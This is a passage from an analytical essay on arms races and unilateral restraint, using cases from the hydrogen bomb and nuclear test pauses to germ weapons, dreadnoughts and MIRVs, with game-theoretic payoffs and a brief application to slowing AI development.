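| Soviet Joe 4 | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| First American superbomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet superbomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

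In the worst plausible case, the United States would have finished between two months ahead and five months behind. York thought such a gap would not have mattered, because a country usually needs several years to go from a first test to a large number of weapons, and the United States had more production capacity. The United States would also have had the King bomb. The area a blast destroys grows with roughly the two-thirds power of the yield, so Mike, with 20 times King's energy, could have destroyed only about seven times the area.

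York considered a longer Soviet delay more likely, because he believed that the American test of Mike had helped the Soviets in two ways. It showed them that a much better design than Joe 4 existed, which gave them a strong reason to look for it. The wind also carried Mike's radioactive debris around the world, and a careful analysis of it might have given them clues to how the device worked.

He also described a best case, in which neither country had the Super by the time Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, and the two leaders agreed to do without it. He put the chance at much less than 50 percent, but thought the benefit would have been large enough to justify some risk.

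The American dates are less certain than they look, because they assume that inventions come at predictable times. The design that Truman's advisers had in mind in 1950 did not work. That year the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found that Teller's group had made errors in its 1946 calculations, and that the bomb would need an enormous amount of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen. Ulam and Teller thought of a different design early in 1951. Bethe, who worked on the bomb after opposing it, compared the surprise to the discovery of fission and thought it would be foolish to count on such miracles. Without Truman's programme, the Americans might have found the idea years later, or earlier while working on something else. But Soviet scientists found a similar design in 1954 and British scientists did a few years later, so the discovery can't have been quite as improbable as Bethe thought.

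### What the Soviets were doing

York had little information about the Soviet programme, and later evidence contradicts part of his argument. In 1946 Soviet physicists reported to their government that a hydrogen bomb might be possible. In June 1948 the government set up a group under the physicist Igor Tamm to study it. Later that year Andrei Sakharov, a member of the group, proposed alternating layers of fusion fuel and uranium, the design that became Joe 4. In 1988, introducing Bethe's essay, York accepted that the Soviet programme had begun in 1949 "if not earlier".

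The Soviets also had a spy, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos. He attended the main American conference on the Super in 1946 and passed what he knew to Moscow, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hydrogen Bomb* (2014). Much of what he could report concerned the design that later failed.

Bethe wrote in 1954 that once the United States announced its programme, the Russians "clearly had no choice but to do the same". Truman's reported words and Bethe's make each country's programme the reason for the other's. But the Soviet work began before the announcement, so it can't have been a response to it, though the announcement may have speeded it up. On 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's statement, the Soviet government ordered construction of the layered bomb. This fits Arneson's warning that the Soviets might give their programme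 higher priority.

The evidence that Mike's debris helped the Soviets is weak. Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague collected fresh snow after the test, hoping to find traces of the device, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain. Yulii Khariton, who directed the Soviet weapons laboratory, later said its methods of analysis had not been good enough to learn anything useful. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), also found no sign that debris from Mike had led to the Soviet design.

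It is more plausible that the American tests spurred the Soviet work. Soviet scientists turned to the better design in the spring of 1954, after Mike and Bravo had shown that multi-megaton bombs were possible. By then they had also found that the layered design was hard to enlarge, so they might have looked for something better without the American tests, though perhaps less urgently. In that case, their first superbomb would have come between November 1955 and York's date of 1957 or 1958.

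Sakharov also rejected the hope that American restraint would have encouraged Soviet restraint. He wrote that Stalin and Lavrentiy Beria, the police chief who ran the nuclear programme, already understood what the weapon could do, and that nothing would have dissuaded them. He thought they would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness, and in either case would have continued their work and tried to exploit the halt. Holloway likewise doubted that American restraint would have changed Stalin's policy. Sakharov's judgement deserves weight because he helped to build the bomb and later became one of the Soviet government's best-known critics. But he was a junior scientist in 1950 and had no part in Stalin's decisions.

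Stalin died in March 1953, before the Soviets had tested any thermonuclear device, so York's best case required his successors, not Stalin, to stop a programme that was about to produce its first result. They tested Joe 4 in August 1953, and nothing suggests that they hesitated.

### What waiting would have risked

If Sakharov and Holloway are right, Stalin would have raced whatever Truman did, so p was close to 100%. The American payoffs are harder to establish, because the people making the decision wanted different things. Strauss wanted to stay ahead, which suggests he preferred T to R, as in the prisoner's dilemma or deadlock. York later blamed much of the arms race on American "technological exuberance", a motive that doesn't require a rival. Acheson deplored the need for the weapon and had helped design a plan for international control of atomic energy, so his preferences look more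 like those of a stag hunt.

Truman's decision was right for both Acheson and Strauss if Stalin was certain to race and the only alternative was to renounce the Super for good. But the United States could also have waited and begun a full programme as soon as it detected a Soviet thermonuclear test. The next table adds this option to the earlier stag hunt numbers. The 1.8 represents York's worst plausible case, in which the United States waits and loses its lead but the two countries end up roughly level.

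| American choice | Soviets hold back | Soviets race |
|---|---|---|
| Renounce for good | 4 | 0 |
| Wait for a Soviet test | 4 | 1.8 |
| Build at once | 3 | 2 |

Building is still better than renouncing if the chance that the Soviets will race is above one third, but building at once is better than waiting only if that chance is above 83%. At 95%, building at once yields 2.05 on average, waiting 1.91 and renouncing 0.2. So even if Truman had been almost certain that Stalin would race, he would have had little to lose by waiting. With Strauss's preference for T over R, building at once would be better at any probability, but the loss from waiting against a racing rival would still be small.

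Strauss would have disputed the 1.8. He believed that if the Americans had begun only after a successful Soviet test, the Soviets would not have given the United States time to catch up. If that is right, waiting is no safer than renunciation. Bundy called the conclusion "almost surely nonsense", and the numbers of atomic bombs on each side support him. To exploit a lead of a few months, the Soviets would have had to use a few hydrogen bombs to threaten or attack a country that could retaliate with more than a thousand atomic bombs. America's earlier atomic monopoly had not let it dictate terms to Moscow, and a brief Soviet lead over a well-armed America would probably have achieved even less.

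By waiting, the United States would mainly have lost its actual lead of about three years over the Soviet Union. That lead would have been valuable if war had broken out, or if the Soviets had moved much faster than York allowed. York's dates also leave out the political danger of waiting. Bundy thought that any president who had held back alone and then faced an apparent Soviet breakthrough would have suffered severe political damage. That danger gave Truman a strong reason to go ahead, but it threatened his presidency more than the country's survival.

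Offering the Soviets a test ban would have been less risky than delaying the bomb unilaterally. Bethe thought such an agreement was not utopian, and that a Russian refusal would help America in world opinion and persuade reluctant scientists to work on the bomb. He also suggested intensifying the theoretical work while postponing major construction. The 1950 design failed, and its replacement did not arrive until the spring of 1951, so the Americans could have spent much of that time negotiating without falling far behind. Bundy found no record that either government ever raised the possibility of a ban with the other.

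## What happened when countries held back alone

In 1950 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union proposed a ban on hydrogen bomb tests. In 1958 both stopped all nuclear tests without a treaty, and the pause lasted almost three years. Governments have also held back alone by destroying germ weapons, scrapping nuclear artillery shells, and refusing to pay for research that other countries were willing to fund.

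People who say a country has no choice but to race are predicting that it will suffer if it holds back. One can test this prediction by asking what each country that held back alone gave up, how valuable that was, what its rivals did, how much the restraint hurt it, and whether it could have reversed course.

### The test pause of 1958–61

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop if others did. The United States and Britain were about to begin their own tests and went ahead. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban would open in Geneva. The Soviets set off two more bombs in early November and then stopped too. The three countries exploded more than 100 devices in 1958 and none in 1959.

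Nothing bound the countries to continue their pause in nuclear testing. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower said that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. Khrushchev said the Soviet Union would not test unless the West did. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960, and Khrushchev later used this to justify resuming Soviet tests.

In July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that nuclear testing would start again in the autumn. Andrei Sakharov passed him a note arguing that this would help the Americans more than the Soviets, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues. The tests began on 1 September, a day or two after Moscow announced them. The Soviets carried out more than fifty in about two months, including one of 50 megatons that is still the largest in history.

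The Soviets had clearly prepared in secret during the pause. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but needed until April 1962 to resume atmospheric tests, which gave the Soviets a head start of nearly eight months in testing their largest weapons. This did little to change the balance, since the Americans had about 22,000 nuclear warheads in 1961 and the Soviets about 2,500. The Americans had also carried out more than twice as many tests before the pause, so the three-year pause may have protected their lead. That would fit Sakharov's view that resuming was a Soviet mistake.

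### Kennedy's pledge of June 1963

On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The promise was public, limited and easy to take back, like the first steps Osgood had recommended the year before. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, and negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty before the end of the month. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it on 5 August.

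The pledge probably made agreement quicker, but both governments already had reasons to want one. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened them eight months earlier. Radioactive fallout had made atmospheric tests unpopular around the world, and both countries had completed large series of them in late 1962. Both could also keep testing underground, where the United States carried out roughly 700 more tests. Neither side was giving up much, so T was not far above R for either, and may have been below it.

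It also helped that atmospheric tests were easy to detect from abroad, as the Americans had found in 1949. Underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the two governments had never agreed on how many inspections a ban on them would need. They therefore banned only the tests they could already monitor.

### An offer refused in 1985 and matched in 1991

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused. Its officials said the Soviets had hurried through their tests beforehand, they could cheat on a ban, and America needed tests to develop new warheads and check old ones. Gorbachev extended the pause several times while the Americans carried out more than twenty tests. He resumed testing in February 1987.

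The Soviet Union gave up about 18 months of nuclear testing but could restart at will. In return, it weakened the argument that nobody could verify a ban, because in 1986 it let American scientists set up seismic instruments near its main test site in Kazakhstan. But its restraint did not persuade the United States to stop testing, because American leaders preferred testing alone to a joint halt.

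Six years later both countries held back much more readily. In August 1991 a failed coup in Moscow raised doubts about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. President George H. W. Bush did not want to wait for a treaty, since the last one on long-range weapons had taken nine years to negotiate. On 27 September he announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range ground missiles, about 2,000 weapons. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Congress voted for an American halt the following year, and the United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since September 1992.

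The offer to stop testing was much the same in 1985 and 1991, but American incentives had changed by 1991. The Soviet alliance in eastern Europe had dissolved, and the United States had little need for new warheads. Many of the short-range weapons Bush gave up could only have hit countries that were now friendly.

Neither side had a right to inspect what the other withdrew. Estimates of the Soviet short-range arsenal in 1991 range from 13,000 to 22,000 weapons, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all of Gorbachev's promises. Russia now has perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 such weapons, and the United States has about 200. That gap could be a serious disadvantage in a European war, but the withdrawal also took thousands of weapons out of a collapsing state, which was Bush's main purpose.

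### Nuclear testing in 2026

The halt in nuclear testing that began in the 1990s is now in doubt. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions and has 188 signatures, according to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association. It isn't in force because nine countries that must ratify it, including the United States, haven't done so. Until then, the inspections it provides for can't begin, though a worldwide network of sensors is working.

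In late 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that he gave the order to the defence department, although the energy department tests warheads, and that senior officials did not later make clear whether he meant explosions. Russia also threatened to resume testing. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny.

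The most specific charge is that in June 2020 China set off a nuclear explosion equivalent to 10 tons of TNT, less than a thousandth of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Kimball says that the seismic data are inconclusive and that such a small explosion could escape detection. A country can also hide a larger one by setting it off in a big underground cavity, which muffles the shock. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the United States blew up conventional explosives in a tunnel in autumn 2026 to learn how to recognise this kind of test.

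In October 2026 the American mission to the United Nations called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). If China did cheat, that would be a good reason to improve detection, but it would not show that America should test too. Experts interviewed in Losey's *Experts* (2025) expected other countries to follow if America resumed full tests, which would give them a chance to catch up. The United States has carried out more than half of all nuclear explosions, so it has the least to learn from another. For a country in that position, mutual restraint (R) may well be worth more than testing alone (T), and a few tiny Chinese tests would not necessarily make testing in response (P) better than holding back (S).

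American and Chinese officials have quietly discussed the 2020 allegation. CNN reported that they also discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites, though Chinese officials denied having proposed any. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). When Trump, Xi and Putin met in November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

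### Germ weapons and the Soviet deception

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced, without waiting for any promise from the Soviet Union, that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. The Pentagon had argued that America needed such weapons to match the Soviets, but Nixon rejected this, as Time's *Defense* recorded that week. Early in 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, which are poisons that living things produce.

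Nixon's government had spent six months reviewing germ weapons and found that they offered no compelling military advantage. They act slowly, and a change in the wind can carry them back to the side that released them. The United States also already had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised Henry Kissinger, added that germ weapons were cheap enough for poor countries to build, so the United States had an interest in discouraging everyone from developing them.

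Britain had already proposed a treaty against biological weapons. The Soviet Union accepted the idea in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but included no inspections. Soviet leaders signed it and then secretly expanded their programme. A new organisation called Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise, ran much of the work. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people and produced or developed weapons based on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

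In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

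Some Soviet scientists thought they were in a race. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed the Americans had just hidden their programme better. American intelligence may have encouraged this mistake. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff reported that the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false information about a secret American germ weapons programme. If so, one part of the American government was undermining the restraint that another part had announced. It is hard to say how much this mattered, because the Soviet programme went back to the 1920s and its directors had other reasons to expand it, including new methods for altering genes.

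No rival has exploited another country's restraint more thoroughly than the Soviet Union did, yet it is hard to find anything the United States lost by giving up its biological weapons. The Soviet programme was a real danger to Americans, but it would have been about as dangerous if Nixon had kept the weapons. An American stock of anthrax would not have protected anyone from Soviet anthrax. Vaccines, drugs and early warning might have, and Nixon's decision allowed research on all of them. A threat to retaliate with germs would have added little to the threat of nuclear retaliation. P was therefore no higher than S, and perhaps lower, since a continuing American programme could have had an accident like the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

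### Missiles against satellites

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to take shelter. In April 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in tests of ground-launched missiles.

More than thirty other countries have made the same promise, beginning with Canada. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted by 155 to 9 to call on all countries to join. But only four countries had ever destroyed a satellite with such a missile, and the other three, Russia, China and India, have not made the pledge. Russia and China voted against the resolution and India abstained. The countries that joined mostly gave up something they had no plans to do.

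The United States gave up very little by pledging not to destroy satellites in missile tests. It had already shown in 2008 that it could destroy one, and it has the most to lose from debris because it depends on satellites more than any rival does. It can still develop these missiles, test them without hitting anything, and jam or blind an enemy's satellites. It could also reverse the pledge whenever it chose. This looks like a case of harmony, in which holding back serves a country's interests whatever its rivals do.

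### Britain's Ten Year Rule

In August 1919 the British cabinet told the armed forces to plan their budgets on the assumption that the Empire would not fight a great war for ten years. In 1928 Winston Churchill, who then ran the Treasury, persuaded the government to restart the ten years every day. The cabinet dropped the rule in March 1932, after Japan had seized Manchuria. By then annual defence spending had fallen to little more than £100 million, from £189 million in 1921–22, when most of the costs of the First World War had already ended.

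The forecast was fairly good. Britain went to war in September 1939, so the expectation of ten years without a great war was correct until September 1929 and wrong only for the last two and a half years of the rule. Germany could not have taken much advantage during that time, because the peace treaty of 1919 still limited its forces and Hitler did not come to power until January 1933.

Holding back made it harder for Britain to rearm later. Years of small orders had led firms that made armour plate, heavy guns and gun mountings to close workshops and lose skilled workers, and money alone could not quickly bring them back. Britain had let part of its ability to build weapons disappear, whereas a country that pauses weapons tests keeps its laboratories.

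Historians disagree about how much of this the rule caused. The Treasury would have pressed for cuts anyway, especially in the Depression, and the government put off serious rearmament for several years after abandoning the rule. Many weapons bought in the 1920s would also have been out of date by 1939. The Spitfire and the radar stations that helped win the Battle of Britain came from work begun in the mid-1930s. The rule's worst feature was probably the 1928 change that made restraint continue automatically unless someone in government challenged it.

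### Limits on stem-cell research

Human embryonic stem cells can grow into almost any tissue in the body. American scientists first isolated them in 1998 using a process that destroys the embryo. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on stem-cell lines that already existed, but not on any created later. Private and state money remained available. Critics warned that the United States would lose its position in a promising field to countries such as Britain, Singapore and South Korea.

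Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, used citations to count how often American and foreign scientists built on 16 early papers about these cells. The American share of world science was already shrinking as other countries spent more, so they compared stem cells with RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. That field also began with an American breakthrough in 1998 but faced no such restriction. If American scientists fell further behind in stem cells than in RNA interference, the funding policy was a likely cause.

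| Period | American research compared with the expected level |
|---|---|
| 2001 | About 51% lower |
| 2002–03 | About 59% lower |
| 2004–07 | About 29% lower |

American research was 35% to 40% below the expected level over the whole period, with the low point in 2003. By 2007 the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant, although the restriction stayed in place until President Obama lifted it in 2009.

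The recovery came mainly from scientists who could find other funding or laboratories. The top 25 American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while other institutions recovered only partly. Harvard's stem-cell institute, founded in 2004, had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not in later years.

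The study may miss part of the harm, because counting citations to old papers can't detect new lines of research that Americans never started. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto turned the skin cells of mice into cells much like embryonic stem cells, a method that needs no embryos and later won him a Nobel Prize. Nobody can say whether an American laboratory with more freedom would have developed it first. Furman and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty about the policy after the 2000 election may also have caused some of the harm they measured.

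Foreign governments mostly changed their policies little at the time, and neither copied the American limits nor started a race in response. The most alarming sign of a foreign lead, a South Korean team's claim to have obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, turned out in 2005 to be a fraud. The limits delayed American research by a few years, but they left so many ways around them that they are weak evidence of how much a complete ban would have set the United States back.

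### When rivals followed and what restraint cost

| Case | What the country gave up | What it was worth | What rivals did | What restraint cost | Could the country reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test pause, 1958–61 | All nuclear tests | A great deal, as both sides were developing new bombs | Soviets paused for nearly three years, then resumed with hardly any warning | Soviet head start of eight months in atmospheric tests | Yes, within weeks underground |
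| Kennedy's pledge, 1963 | Atmospheric tests | Little, as underground tests continued | Soviets agreed to a treaty within two months | Very little | Yes, within months |
| Soviet test pause, 1985–87 | All nuclear tests | A moderate amount | United States kept testing | 18 months of tests | Yes, at once |
| Nuclear initiatives, 1991 | Short-range nuclear weapons | Little after the Cold War | Soviets replied in eight days, but Russia may not have finished | Russia has several times as many today | Partly, by building new warheads |
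| American test pause since 1992 | All nuclear tests | Little for the most experienced country | Other major powers had stopped by 1996, with disputed charges of tiny tests since | Little so far | Yes, with some preparation |
| Germ weapons, 1969 | The whole arsenal | Little for a nuclear power | Soviets signed a ban and secretly expanded their programme | Almost nothing | Yes, within a few years |
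| Satellite pledge, 2022 | Destructive missile tests | Little | Allies joined, but Russia, China and India did not | Almost nothing | Yes, at once |
| Ten Year Rule, 1919–32 | Military spending | Little at first, much more by the 1930s | Germany rearmed after the rule had ended | Lost factories and skills | Only slowly |
| Stem-cell limits, 2001–09 | Some federal funding | A moderate amount | Other countries carried on | A few years of reduced research | Yes |

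Rivals mostly followed when they had their own reasons to stop. The Soviets were tired of fallout in 1963 and afraid of losing control of their nuclear weapons in 1991. In 1985 the Americans still wanted to test nuclear weapons, so Gorbachev's pause in testing achieved little until American aims changed.

Being able to see what a rival is doing helps only if the rival is already willing to hold back too. Everyone could see an atmospheric nuclear test, whereas a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax, which made the Soviet deception over biological weapons in the 1970s possible. But being seen did not stop the Americans from testing throughout Gorbachev's pause, or Russia from destroying its satellite.

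How much a country loses by holding back also depends on whether it has a substitute for what it gives up and whether it can start again quickly. The United States had nuclear weapons in place of germ weapons, and underground tests in place of atmospheric ones. The Soviet germ programme was the worst betrayal in the table but did the United States almost no harm, while the Ten Year Rule may have done the most damage of any case, although no rival exploited it while it lasted. A government that asks only whether its rival will follow overlooks these factors, and would have concluded that Nixon should have kept his germ weapons.

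Slowing AI development would leave a country's researchers and data centres in place, so it would be easier to reverse than Britain's cuts. It would be harder to verify than a halt to atmospheric tests, because satellites can't show what a data centre is being used for. And if the most advanced models did bring a decisive advantage, a country without them would have no obvious substitute.

### Countries choose what to give up

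These cases probably make restraint look easier than it is. States tend to give up what they value least, and their rivals often value it little too. Suppose rivals match restraint 60% of the time when a technology is worth little and 10% of the time when it is worth a lot. If nine out of ten known cases involve technologies worth little, rivals will have matched restraint in 55% of all known cases. In one of the earlier stag hunt examples, restraint was the better choice if the rival had less than about a 49% chance of responding to it by racing. A government that relied on the 55% average would put that chance at 45% and hold back. If the technology was one of the valuable ones, the chance would actually be 90%, and racing would have been the better choice.

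Nixon's decision to give up germ weapons wasn't necessarily a sacrifice, because by 1969 he and his advisers thought the weapons were worth little. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* describes an arsenal of seven agents, including anthrax and botulinum toxin, loaded into bomblets and spray tanks. Nixon gave it up just when 25 years of work had produced usable weapons, but the effort spent building the arsenal doesn't show how valuable it was.

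The well-known cases can also understate how often restraint works, because a weapon that no country built often leaves historians little to study. The Soviet germ programme, by contrast, is famous partly because it was such a shocking betrayal. Nobody has a complete list of the times governments considered racing and decided not to, so we can't calculate a true success rate from the well-known cases.

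One way to reduce the problem is to look only at technologies that were clearly valuable. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for harm that would not directly affect them. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws on three of its case studies, which cover nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere), and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine faster.

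AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values geoengineering at between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Most of that benefit would go to people outside the country doing the spraying, but if that country gained even a tenth of the lower figure, it would gain $100 billion a year. No country has tried geoengineering on a large scale, and opposition from scientists has held back even the research. This is good evidence against the idea that somebody will always build whatever is profitable.

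It is less informative about races between hostile powers. A government that refuses to allow a challenge trial doesn't give a rival a weapon, and a country that lets others cool the planet may benefit without contributing. These technologies can have a high R or a high T and still have a tolerable S. The definition also leaves out most of the cases in the table, because Nixon, Bush and Gorbachev held back largely for their own countries' benefit.

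When American officials call AI the key to global dominance, they place it among the most valuable technologies, where examples of restraint are scarce. The closest case in the table is the nuclear test pause of 1958–61, when both superpowers went 34 months without something they badly wanted.

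## What happened when countries raced because they felt compelled

Racing can also leave a country worse off. Before 1914 Britain and Germany raced to build battleships. After 1945 the Soviet Union raced to end the American atomic monopoly, and around 1970 the United States hurried to put several warheads on each of its missiles. In each case leaders said they could not safely do otherwise. One can judge whether they were right by asking what the country wanted from the race, what it gave up, and whether it ended up safer.

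### Battleships before the First World War

Under laws passed in 1898 and 1900, Germany began to build a fleet strong enough to fight the Royal Navy in the North Sea. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the programme, wanted two capital ships (the largest warships) for every three Britain had. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Making of a Naval Race*, he expected such a fleet to deter a British attack and to force Britain to accept Germany as an equal world power.

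In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was faster than earlier battleships and carried more than twice as many heavy guns. Sandhaus points out in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that the new design made older ships obsolete and so removed Britain's existing advantage. But rivals would probably have built such ships anyway, since the United States had authorised two in 1905 and Japan had started a similar one.

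Germany switched to the new dreadnought type, and in 1908 it raised its building rate from three large ships a year to four. British ministers suspected it of building even faster in secret. In 1909 they feared that Germany might have 17 or even 21 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, but it had only nine by then. The British cabinet had been arguing over whether to order four ships or six, and it eventually ordered eight.

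| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Naval spending around 1906 | About £31 million | About £12 million |
| Naval spending around 1913 | About £49 million | About £23 million |
| Dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service or under construction in 1914 | 45 | 26 |

Germany had 58% of Britain's total by this count. History Learning's *The Naval Race 1906 to 1914* gives 38 British ships and 24 German ones, or 63%. Both are below the 67% Tirpitz wanted, and Germany was struggling to raise money for more ships.

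The fleet also failed to win British concessions. Britain settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and brought battleships home to face Germany. Those agreements had other causes, but the fleet gave Britain a reason to stay close to Germany's enemies. During the war the battle fleet spent most of its time in port and never broke the British blockade. Submarines did Britain much more harm, though Tirpitz had spent far less on them.

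Britain had a better claim than Germany that it could not come second in the naval race before the First World War. Winston Churchill, who ran the navy from 1911, called the British fleet a necessity and the German fleet more of a luxury. Britain imported most of its grain and had a small army, so a defeat at sea could have starved it or opened it to invasion. Germany could lose its whole fleet and still have the strongest army in Europe. Coming second was therefore close to ruin for Britain and quite tolerable for Germany. Britain achieved its aim of keeping command of the sea, though the 1909 scare over German shipbuilding probably made it buy more ships than it needed.

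### The failed naval holiday

Britain had cut its naval building programme after 1906 and ordered only two large ships in 1908, partly in the hope of an international agreement. Germany refused to discuss limits at the Hague peace conference of 1907 and sped up its own building the next year.

In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to seek a reduction in German naval building. The Germans wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a future European war, but Britain refused. The next month Churchill suggested a "naval holiday". If Germany skipped the three ships it planned for 1913, Britain would skip the five it would otherwise build in reply. He repeated the idea in 1913, and Germany turned it down again.

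A naval holiday, or mutual pause in building warships, would have saved Britain and Germany money but left Britain ahead. Tirpitz preferred to keep building even if Britain did too, as a country does in deadlock. 1914-1918-online describes the later talk of a holiday as propaganda and argues that neither government would accept an agreement that put it at a disadvantage. Yet Germany ended the race behind Britain, after paying for all the extra ships. Tirpitz had preferred the race to a mutual pause because he misjudged how the race would end.

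Historians disagree about how much the race mattered. Defence-in-Depth's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (2016) calls it a genuine contest, while many historians of the Royal Navy give more weight to Britain's other rivals and its worldwide commitments. According to 1914-1918-online, the race did not cause the decision for war in 1914, but it made both countries more hostile and distrustful. Losing it also added to German leaders' fear that their country was losing its place among the world powers, which made them more willing to take risks in July 1914.

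### Why several warheads reward striking first

The first long-range missiles carried one warhead each. In the 1960s American engineers developed multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let a single missile send warheads to several targets.

Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one silo. With one warhead per missile, a country that fires everything destroys 500 enemy missiles and has none left, while its victim still has 500. With three warheads per missile, the attacker can hit all 1,000 silos twice using 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. Each side then has a reason to fire first in a crisis, if only because it fears the other will.

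Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* (2010) explains that extra warheads made each missile more useful for attack and each silo a more valuable target. Better accuracy strengthened both effects. Missiles on submarines were much less of a problem because an attacker could not find them all.

### The American decision to deploy MIRVs

American officials often justified MIRVs as a way to overwhelm the missile defences that the Soviets were building around Moscow. But *The Origin of MIRV* traces the idea to 1961–62, when planners found that they had more targets than missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, also cited MIRVs to argue against buying more missiles or building an American missile defence. A 1972 treaty limited missile defences to very low levels, which removed one of the main public reasons for building MIRVs, but the United States kept them, just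 as it had kept working on the atomic bomb after the German threat had faded.

The United States first tested MIRVs in August 1968, before the Soviets had a comparable system. In 1969 Gerard Smith, who headed the government's arms control agency, proposed that both countries stop where they were. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) quotes a warning that reached the White House that June: if 400 of the largest Soviet missiles carried eight warheads each, they could deliver 3,200 accurate warheads against America's Minuteman missiles, and a ban on MIRVs would then look attractive.

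A ban would have been easiest before testing was complete, because satellites and radar could detect test flights, but counting the warheads inside a finished missile required inspectors. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that a moratorium meant trusting an unpredictable adversary. President Nixon wanted to keep America's technical lead and did not let Smith propose a ban when exploratory talks began that autumn.

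In April 1970, under pressure from Congress, the Americans proposed a ban. It covered testing and deployment but not production, and it required on-site inspections. Kieninger argues that Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, designed it for the Soviets to reject. The Soviets, who still needed to test, offered to ban production and deployment but not testing, with no inspections. Each government offered to give up what it needed least. Because the Americans never made a serious offer, we can't tell whether the Soviets would have accepted one.

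### How the lead turned

The first Minuteman III, which carried three warheads, went on alert in North Dakota on 19 August 1970, according to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *50th anniversary first Minuteman III placed on alert at Minot*. Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that America would keep its lead in warheads throughout the new five-year arms agreement, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs.

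The Soviets began deploying missiles with multiple warheads in 1974, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008), or in 1975, according to *The Origin of MIRV*. Their missiles were larger than America's and could carry more warheads. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, each country had about 2,200 warheads on land-based missiles in 1975. By 1980 the Soviet number had risen to 5,630, while the American number had not changed. The United States stayed ahead in total warheads, as Kissinger had forecast, but the Soviets had overtaken it in warheads on land-based missiles.

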